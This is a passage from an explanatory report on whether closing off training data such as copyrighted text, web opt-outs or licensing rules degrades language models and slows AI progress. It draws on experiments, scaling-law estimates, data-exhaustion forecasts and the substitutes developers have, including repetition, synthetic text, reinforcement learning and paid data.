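The result for fiction reflects the choice of tests as much as the value of novels. Fiction made the model's writing more varied, but that counts towards only one of the nine skills. None of the tests required the model to write a story or follow a plot, and the team says a fair assessment of fiction would need new benchmarks.

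### Ways around the Norwegian loss

The benefit of protected works almost disappeared when the team started from an existing model. They repeated the main comparison by further training Mistral 7B, a model trained mostly on English, on each Norwegian dataset. The total score was 480.3 without the protected works and 483.0 with them, a difference of 0.6%. Both scores were far above those of the models trained from scratch.

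One explanation is that Mistral had already learned so much from other languages that more good text added little. Another is that its training data already included similar copyrighted works. Mistral hasn't published its training data, so de la Rosa and colleagues couldn't tell which was right. The difference matters for restrictions because, in the second case, the Norwegian developer would be benefiting indirectly from closed data, as the small image models in earlier sections did through their captioners and encoders.

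Teaching the model to follow instructions also helped. Research assistants wrote nearly 5,000 examples of instructions with good answers. After training on these, the model without protected works scored 445.4, higher than the model with protected works had scored before instruction training. At least on these tests, the examples made up for the 27 billion words it lacked. The model with protected works also improved, to 458.4, but the gap between the two shrank from 6.7% to 2.9%.

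### A large model that respects opt-outs

The largest model built on opt-out-compliant text is probably the 70-billion-parameter version of *Apertus*, a Swiss project that applied opt-outs from January 2025 to older web crawls. It trained on 15 trillion tokens in over 1,800 languages, so a developer who respected the opt-outs of early 2025 could still collect as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.

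In their own assessment, Apertus's developers report that the model comes close to the best fully open models on multilingual benchmarks and sometimes beats models with undisclosed training data. There's no matching model trained without the filter, and Apertus also differs from its competitors in network design, training algorithm and languages, with about 40% of its training text in languages other than English. Any difference in scores could come from these choices.

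It also used a method called Goldfish, which leaves some tokens out of the training loss so the model can't learn long passages word for word. According to the team, this prevented verbatim recall even of passages the model had seen 128 times, without hurting performance. That would help a developer who has lost access to some data and wants to repeat the rest, because the model would be less likely to copy the repeated text.

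### Open image collections

The largest recent open image collection, described in *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026), contains 103.8 million captioned images, selected from 2.9 billion and released under a permissive licence. A model with 4 billion parameters trained only on this collection reached what its developers call competitive scores on GenEval and DPG-Bench. But most of the images came from general web crawls, so this isn't really a test of leaving closed data out.

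| Source | Images (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LAION and COYO, from web crawls | 64.8 | 62% |
| Images generated by other models | 13.8 | 13% |
| Flickr photographs under a Creative Commons attribution licence | 11.0 | 11% |
| Megalith, also from Flickr | 8.0 | 8% |
| Conceptual 12M, from the web | 6.2 | 6% |

The licences on LAION and COYO don't cover the photographs, for the same reason that FineWeb's licence doesn't cover its web pages. Aubin and colleagues removed 2.4 million images that came from stock-photo agencies and other blocked domains, and another 3.4 million that seemed to have watermarks. They say explicitly that this filtering is not legal clearance.

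The generated images came from Z-Image and two FLUX models, and one of the four captioning models was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, so the collection also draws indirectly on closed data. Still, the model trained on it did well on simple prompts without the pictures that the filters caught from the big photo agencies' sites. This shows that a developer depends little on those agencies for scores on such prompts.

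Creative Commons photographs would make a cleaner test. CommonCanvas, an earlier project, gathered about 70 million of them for training image generators, though some of their licences forbid commercial use or changes to the work. MONET used the part under a plain attribution licence, which had 14.6 million images before filtering. Eleven million is still several times more than the 1.28 million ImageNet photographs that were enough for everyday objects, but it's less likely to be enough for particular people, products or artistic styles.

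### Withholding dangerous knowledge

Developers sometimes leave data out to keep a model from gaining an ability. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained language models on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models knew much less about that subject, but their general abilities did not noticeably decline. The effect of filtering was also considerably more durable than that of safeguards added after training, though it isn't a guarantee.

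Unlike the newspaper experiment, this one filtered documents by content rather than by site. Removing news publishers' sites left copies of their articles elsewhere, and the model's knowledge barely changed. A content filter can remove material on a subject wherever it appears, including in copies. Access restrictions mostly work like the filter on news sites.

### General ability and narrow knowledge

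These results suggest that models lose narrow knowledge more easily than general abilities, such as answering exam questions or writing fluent English. General abilities can be learned from so many sources that they survive the loss of many of them, whereas only a few documents contain a given piece of narrow knowledge. The biology experiment fits this explanation well, and the medical one fits it weakly.

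But some results don't fit this pattern. The models trained on openly licensed data were clearly worse at common sense, which is a very general ability. Fluency in Norwegian, also a general ability, suffered when newspapers were left out. And a small English model performed almost as well without the newspapers' sites, even though the facts newspapers report are often narrow.

The number of accessible sources that cover the same material explains these cases better than how general the material is. A news story may concern a single event, but hundreds of sites repeat it. Everyday common sense is all over the web, but it's scarce in patents, court decisions and scientific papers. A restriction therefore does the most damage when it closes all the good sources of something at once. A rule against unlicensed text does this to hobby blogs, and an agreement among a small country's publishers could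 do it to the country's newspapers.

Ordinary benchmarks are bad at detecting the loss of rare material because their questions are mostly about widely known facts, which many documents cover. If a model could no longer answer any questions about one rare disease or the history of one town, its MMLU score might not change. Measuring that loss requires questions written from the missing documents, like those based on the *Times*, and a model large enough to have learned the answers.

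## Does closing off data slow AI progress, and for how long?

Closing off half of the text available for training would probably delay general-purpose language models by a few months to a few years. It wouldn't lower their long-run rate of improvement unless the closure kept growing. The range is wide because the delay depends on how quickly developers learn to get more out of the same data, which nobody has measured well. Small developers, and fields where data come from few sources, would lose more than the largest companies.

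### The argument for a brake

Some people who worry about advanced AI have proposed restricting training data to slow its progress. The forum post *Should we push for requiring AI training data to be licensed?* starts from the view that slower AI progress leaves more time for safety research. Its writer, whom one reply calls Christian, argues that requiring licenses for training data would leave language models with much less to learn from. Lawsuits are expensive, so Christian suggests funding artists' lawsuits against OpenAI over its image generator DALL-E 2, as the investor Peter Thiel funded lawsuits against the news site Gawker.

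Restricting training data slows AI progress only if progress depends on getting more data, someone can close off that data, and developers have no replacement when they need one.

Many opponents of restrictions agree that they would slow AI progress. *Don't Let Copyright Kill American AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, warns that a court ruling against fair use could have a "massive chilling effect" on AI development. An article in Lawfare calls copyright lawsuits an existential threat to the leading American developers. Opponents have a reason to stress the damage, just as Christian has a reason to hope for it.

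In reply to Christian's post, one critic objects that the rule would favour giant companies that can pay for licences, and places with little respect for the law. Another argues that it might push developers towards agents trained by trial and error, which need much less copyrighted text but seem more dangerous than models that imitate human writing. A third writes that anyone who wants to ban these models should say so instead of using copyright to do it.

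In another discussion, *Are lawsuits against AGI companies extending AGI timelines?*, a commenter thinks lawsuits speed AI up very slightly because they make developers take simulated data more seriously. They also expect a smaller dataset to make "a difference of a few hours' training time". None of these critics offers a measurement, but the scaling law allows a rough check of the claim about training time.

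### How much worse does the model get?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists data, computation and better algorithms as the three inputs to progress, and describes both the amount and the quality of data as important. The Chinchilla law estimates the effect of the amount with the term B/D^b, which is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. The original paper estimated B = 410.7 and b = 0.28, so for 10 trillion tokens the term is 410.7/(10¹³)^0.28, or 0.094. Halving the tokens multiplies the term by 2^0.28, or 1.21, which adds 0.02 to the loss.

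The constants are disputed. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) tried to replicate the original estimates and got b = 0.3658 and B ≈ 2,085. With the larger exponent, each halving of the data raises the term by 29% instead of 21%. But the term is only 0.037 at 10 trillion tokens, so the same closure raises the loss by less.

| Share of 10 trillion tokens lost | Added loss, original constants | Added loss, refitted constants |
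|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 99% | 0.25 | 0.16 |

Even the refit may not settle which constants are right. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on how uncertain such estimates are, points out that the usual fitting method starts from a grid of guesses whose limits and spacing are chosen entirely by rule of thumb. Both sets of constants also come from training runs on far fewer than 10 trillion tokens of text.

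A rise of 0.02 means the model is about as uncertain about the next token as if it had 2% more equally likely options. A developer can offset that with a larger model. Under the original constants, a model with 500 billion parameters would have to grow to about 6.5 times its size to make up for losing half of its 10 trillion tokens, and training it would take about 3.3 times the original computation. Under the refitted constants, it would have to grow to only 2.3 times its size, and training would take 1.2 times the original computation.

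According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that tracks the industry, the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, developers who needed 3.3 times as much computation to make up for closed data would have it in about nine months, and those who needed 1.2 times as much would have it in about five weeks. Neither delay would slow progress much. Each use of the resulting model would also take more computation, because the model would be larger.

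If 90% of the text were gone, no increase in model size could make up for it. Adding parameters to a 500-billion-parameter model can lower the loss by at most about 0.04 under either set of constants, which is less than the closure adds. The law therefore predicts a mild effect from removing half the text and a serious one from removing nearly all of it.

The figures above assume that the lost text is a random sample. *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, separates shortages of quantity (more of what the developer already has), quality (better demonstrations of the same skills) and coverage (knowledge or skills that the dataset lacks). The Chinchilla law describes only quantity. Closures fall most heavily on news and large professional sites, so they also reduce quality and coverage, and the figures probably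 understate the harm in the subjects those sites cover.

### When does public text run out?

Closing off text does little harm to a developer who hasn't yet used all the text that is still open. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), Epoch AI's latest projection, estimates the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projects that developers will be using all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about an eighth of the central estimate.

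The date when the text runs out depends on how much developers overtrain their models. Many train smaller models on more text than the Chinchilla law recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that Meta overtrained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 by a factor of ten. If everyone overtrained by a factor of five, the text would run out in 2027, and at a factor of 100 it would have run out in 2025.

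If computation grows fivefold a year and developers follow the Chinchilla law, their datasets grow by the square root of five, or about 2.2 times a year. Closing half the stock would then bring the projected shortage forward by about ten months, and closing 90% would bring it forward by just under three years. Before the shortage, the main effect on developers would be having less text to choose from.

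Earlier forecasts of this kind were too pessimistic. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of ML data?* projected that high-quality text would run out before 2026, with central estimates in 2024. Two years later, the group moved the date to about 2028 because two findings had raised its estimate of usable text. Carefully filtered web pages were at least as useful as books and scientific papers, which multiplied the estimate by five. Models could also train on the same text several times, which multiplied it by another two to five. The supply of usable data depends partly on developers' methods, so a forecast that holds those methods fixed will tend to predict shortages too early.

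Running out of text wouldn't stop progress immediately either. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that by training larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens, developers could gain as much as they would from up to 100 times more computation with unlimited text. After that, the gains level off. The researchers expect that progress beyond 2030 will need new methods and that developers will find some.

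### Can anyone close the text?

Website blocks are a weak way to close off data because they mostly stop the collection of future text and leave old copies in circulation. A legal duty to license training data, which Christian wanted, could also cover the copies developers already hold.

Such a rule could come from the courts. *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (Sag, 2025) counted more than 30 American copyright lawsuits over AI in March 2025, and in July the law professor Edward Lee (2025) told the US Senate that 44 were pending. But lawsuits come after the copying, and *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2025) found that the rules in the EU, the United States and the Asia-Pacific region are also mostly reactive, with gaps in enforcement.

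A national rule also doesn't bind developers in other countries. Sag has little doubt that China would change its copyright law almost immediately, and probably retrospectively, if the Communist Party thought the law was holding back its AI industry. A strict American ruling would still matter because many of the leading developers are American, but it would slow the most advanced models only as long as no foreign competitor was close behind.

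### Repeating the text that is left

Repeating the remaining text is the cheapest way to replace lost text, and it makes up for almost all of the missing quantity when the cut is moderate. Two passes over 5 trillion tokens are equivalent to 9.8 trillion fresh ones under the effective-data formula, using the older estimate of R = 15 for autoregressive models. A developer who no longer has access to half of 10 trillion tokens can therefore train on the rest twice, using the same amount of computation as before, and the model's loss will be less than 0.001 higher.

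If 90% of a 10-trillion-token collection is removed, training for ten passes over the remaining trillion tokens is equivalent to training once on 7.8 trillion different tokens. The loss rises by about 0.007, compared with 0.09 for a single pass over the remaining text. If 99% is removed, 100 passes over the remaining 100 billion tokens are equivalent to only 1.6 trillion different tokens, and the estimated rise in loss is 0.06. That estimate is too low, because a standard model would overfit long before the hundredth pass. Diffusion models and strongly regularised autoregressive models tolerate more repetition, though researchers have tested this only on much smaller collections.

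Repeating text can't make up for lost data if a developer already repeats its text as often as is useful. In that case, losing half of that text halves the developer's effective data. Epoch AI's projection of 300 trillion tokens already includes the gain from repetition, so anyone using it can't count that gain again.

### Generated text

Developers can also have a model rewrite existing documents or write new ones. This practice is well established, but it is much less clear how much real text it can replace. In the Berkeley lecture *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*, Tramel (2026), a researcher at the chip company NVIDIA, presents text amplified by models as an answer to the data shortage.

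In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought generated text had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. Two years later, Forethought still reports that training on generated text alone often works less well than mixing in some human writing. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a study of which improvements have mattered most since 2019, suggests testing whether developers gain more from a small, good collection by having a model expand it or by simply repeating it. The best small-scale evidence for expansion is Kim and colleagues' distilled model, which was trained partly on text written by an ensemble of models.

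This approach suits mathematics, where a program can check much of the output, but is poorly suited to experimental science. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* points out that published papers report results but rarely record the failed experiments, design decisions and discussions that led to them. A model can generate a plausible account of a failed experiment, but someone may have to run the experiment to check it.

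### Training on tasks instead of text

The most successful replacement for restricted data so far is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The developer gives the model a problem, such as software with a bug, and rewards the attempts that pass a set of tests. Nobody has to supply a written solution, so a newspaper can't prevent this kind of training by blocking crawlers.

Companies have invested heavily in these training environments. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, call the environments central to how leading developers train their models. They cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. IEEE Spectrum puts the industry's investment in the billions. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute the major gains of late 2025 to more computation for reinforcement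 learning.

Epoch AI's figures fit this account. Its capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. Since then, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year, while models without this kind of reasoning have improved by only 6. The training method may not explain all of the difference, because reasoning models also use more computation for each answer and companies have put most of their effort into them.

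Reinforcement learning replaces only part of what text provides. It starts from a model that has already learned language and facts from human writing, and it works best where success is easy to check. Forethought thinks the gains from reinforcement learning still carry over poorly to other kinds of task, so developers may have to build training environments for each type of work. Some environments also depend on human work, for example when the task is to reproduce real software.

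### Buying data and paying people to make it

A company with enough money can license closed data. Fortune (2024) described OpenAI and Google as racing to secure good sources of text and sometimes paying for them. The cost per word need not be high. If a developer spent $1 billion on 5 trillion tokens, half of a 10-trillion-token collection, it would pay $200 per million tokens. A 100,000-word book, or about 125,000 tokens, would cost $25, roughly the price of a hardback.

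Finding and paying the owners is harder. Five trillion tokens is as much text as 40 million such books, and much of it belongs to people who run small websites. Mike Masnick, who owns one, argues in Techdirt's *We're Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025) that even his site's 80,000 articles are worth very little to a model trained on billions of documents. He also thinks almost everyone would earn only a tiny amount from a system like Cloudflare's, which charges crawlers for each page. Large publishers can negotiate, but for a small site, negotiating could cost more than the text is worth.

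Private data is another possible source. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to use data such as private messages on a large scale, because of legal problems and because competing platforms hold them. Companies' internal records are valuable for teaching a model how people do their jobs, but Forethought says companies' strong default is to refuse to let AI firms train on them. AI firms win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought expects this to change through exclusive deals, in which a model trained on a company's records works only for that company. Such deals would avoid helping competitors, but the model would learn more slowly than if many companies pooled their records.

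Developers can also pay people to produce new data. Forethought cites reports that OpenAI has paid former investment bankers to build financial models as examples for its systems. This avoids disputes over access and can target the specific skills a model lacks. Paying people to write trillions of tokens of ordinary text would be too expensive, so this approach helps with quality and coverage much more than with quantity.

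### A delay or a lower rate?

A closure can set developers back once, or it can make them improve more slowly for as long as it lasts. Suppose that better methods let developers get g times as much out of the same text each year, and that a closure removes a share f of the text all at once. The developer is left with a fraction 1 − f of the effective data it would have had, and needs g^t = 1/(1 − f) to get back to where it was. The delay in years is therefore:

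t = ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(g)

If half the text is closed off, the delay is one year when g is 2 and 3.8 years when g is 1.2. After that, the developer improves at the same rate as before but stays that far behind where it would have been.

| Share closed | Efficiency grows 20% a year | 50% a year | 100% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 months | 3 months | 2 months |
| 50% | 3.8 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
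| 90% | 12.6 years | 5.7 years | 3.3 years |

These delays apply to a developer that has already used all the text it can get and can catch up only by using data better. A developer that can also enlarge its model, buy data or train on checkable tasks will catch up sooner. The delay also shrinks if progress speeds up. If g were 1.2 now and later rose to 2, a developer with half the text would then reach each new level of effective data one year late instead of 3.8 years late.

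Closing more text every year does lower the growth rate of effective data. If g is 1.2 and owners close another 10% of the remaining text each year, effective data grow by a factor of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, or 8% a year instead of 20%. If owners close 17% a year, effective data stop growing. If g is 2, closing 10% a year only reduces growth from 100% to 80%.

To have that effect, the closure has to cover text that developers already hold. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that web text grows by only 3% a year. If developers keep their old copies and owners close every new page, effective data grow by 20% a year at g = 1.2, instead of about 24%. The models would also gradually fall behind on current events, which this calculation leaves out because it covers only the quantity of data. Website blocks leave developers with their old copies, so they are unlikely to lower the growth rate much. A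 court ruling or law could lower it a great deal if it made developers give up their old copies and allowed them only a shrinking set of licensed works.

### How fast does data efficiency improve?

No one has a reliable value of g for language models. Most studies measure how much less computation a model needs each year to reach the same performance. That reduction can come from using fewer operations per token, which doesn't reduce the amount of text the model needs.

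Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) made the best-known estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, by fitting an extended version of the Chinchilla law to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. Their version treats better methods as multiplying the parameters by one constant factor each year and the data by another. The product of these factors is the yearly gain in computation. They found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. If all of that gain came from data, g, the yearly factor for data, would be 2.7. If it came equally from parameters and data, g would be about 1.6.

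*Pretraining progress is mostly data* separates the effects of newer data and newer network designs by training small models with combinations of seven designs and seven public text collections, representing 2019 to 2025. Newer collections cut the computation needed by a factor of 1.51 a year, and newer designs by 1.24. The larger figure reflects better-chosen text, not growth in what a model learns from a fixed collection.

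The table compares the published figures. With half the text closed, the delay equals the time it takes data efficiency to double.

| Evidence | What grew | Yearly factor | Delay if half the text closes and g equals this factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute efficiency, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 | 8 months |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Compute efficiency from better text | 1.51 | 1.7 years |
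| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Compute efficiency from better designs | 1.24 | 3.2 years |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) | Compute efficiency from core learning methods since 2018 | 1.3 | 2.6 years |
| Dorner (2021), as Ho and colleagues report it | Data efficiency in games and simulated control tasks | 1.6 to 5.3 | 5 to 18 months |

Only Dorner's study measured data efficiency directly, and it concerned programs that learn by trial and error in video games and simulations. The figure of 1.3 is an informal estimate from a writer who says he isn't an expert in training language models.

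The high estimates may not apply today. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that replacing an older network design, the LSTM, with the transformer, the basis of current language models, accounts for 72% of the measured gains on a logarithmic scale. The switch also helps more as models grow, so the effect of making models larger looks like algorithmic progress. Epoch AI acknowledges in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that other reasonable assumptions could shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

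Several of these sources argue that better data explains most of the recent progress. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that it has contributed far more than nearly any change to the algorithms. If he is right, closing off data could also reduce g, because developers find better text by filtering a very large pool, which a closure would shrink. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* adds that most of its collections are selections from the same web archive, and that such selection can't keep improving forever.

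Scarcity might push g the other way. Leading companies have spent far more on computation than on data, and Villalobos and colleagues expect that to reverse if data become the main constraint. Methods for training on little text have advanced quickly since researchers began working on them seriously in 2025. Kim and colleagues estimate a 5.17-fold data saving for models trained from scratch. If this held for large models, it alone would make up for losing about 80% of the text.

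Forethought takes this argument furthest. It reasons that much more efficient learning must be possible because people learn from far less data than language models do. If AI systems took over AI research, they might find more efficient methods within a year or so, and methods found on computer tasks would probably work on other tasks too, much as the transformer moved from text to images and sound. Forethought expects data shortages to slow this process but would be surprised if they more than doubled the time it takes. It acknowledges that it's unclear how much the data efficiency of language models has improved so far. The forecast also depends on AI systems being able to automate AI research, which Forethought says a data shortage might significantly delay.

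Values of g between 1.2 and 2 seem reasonable for language models, but the evidence doesn't rule out lower ones. With g at 1.05, losing half the text would set developers back 14 years if they had no other way to catch up.

### Restrictions and progress since 2023

Since 2023, restrictions on training data have spread quickly, especially on the largest sites, while the best score on Epoch AI's capability index has kept rising. At first glance, this seems to refute the argument that restricting data slows AI progress.

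Nobody knows how fast AI would have progressed without the restrictions, because several other things changed at the same time. Training computation grew fivefold a year, and reasoning models arrived in 2024. Forethought believes that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more internet text, and that new methods such as reinforcement learning kept up the overall pace. That's plausible, but Forethought doesn't measure the difference. The slower growth of models without reasoning could reflect a shortage of text or a loss of interest in building them.

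The restrictions were also too limited to have had a visible effect. Across whole web collections, they covered only 5 to 7% of the text in April 2024, and developers could still use the copies they had made earlier. By the Chinchilla law with the original constants, losing that much of 10 trillion tokens adds less than 0.002 to the loss, which is too small a change to detect in an index that rises by 14 points a year. Restrictions of this size didn't stop progress, but that is little evidence of what would happen if half the text were closed off, or if the restrictions also covered old copies.

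### Who is slowed

Closing off data hurts small developers more than large ones. A company that can consider spending $1 billion on training environments can also buy licences, hire experts and train a larger model to make up for missing text. A new company has none of these options and no archive of data collected before the blocks. Masnick expects the move towards a closed web to concentrate power in the companies it is meant to restrain. If he's right, restrictions could reduce the number of competitors while barely slowing the leaders.

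Academics are especially vulnerable to data restrictions because they rely on free archives. In BuzzStream's survey, more of the leading news sites barred Common Crawl than opted out of training Google's Gemini, so publishers who want to keep their work from large AI companies often block the source that universities use. This makes it harder for researchers outside the companies to study how training data affect a model, and a government would need some of that evidence to decide whether restrictions work.

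Countries with strict rules mainly slow their own developers. A company can train a model where the law is looser, unless the country where it sells the model applies its own rules to models trained elsewhere, as the EU tries to do. A large market can do this more credibly than a small one. A rule in one country also gives an advantage to developers who don't follow it, which is a problem for someone who wants to slow AI everywhere.

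The effect of closing off data may vary even more between fields. General English text comes from millions of sources that repeat one another, so closing some of them does little. In commercial music, three companies own most of the important recordings and can together refuse to license them or set a price. So far this has made training more expensive and given the companies some control over which products exist.

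Privacy law and hospitals' own caution keep most patient records closed, and training a model on more of the open web can't replace what those records contain. The experiment that put medical websites back into a training set produced only a small gain, but websites are a poor substitute for patient records. Withholding the records could hold back a particular medical ability for many years while general ability continues to grow.

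Robotics lacks data mostly because no one has recorded it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots had a success rate of 89.4% on a set of simulated handling tasks but only 12% on real household tasks. Part of that gap comes from differences between the tasks, but the figures suggest that simulated practice is a weak substitute for real practice. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, developers would have about 300 years of experience per job to train on. Collecting the data would be fairly quick if workers and employers agreed. In these fields, the need for their consent could limit progress more than any restriction on web data does.
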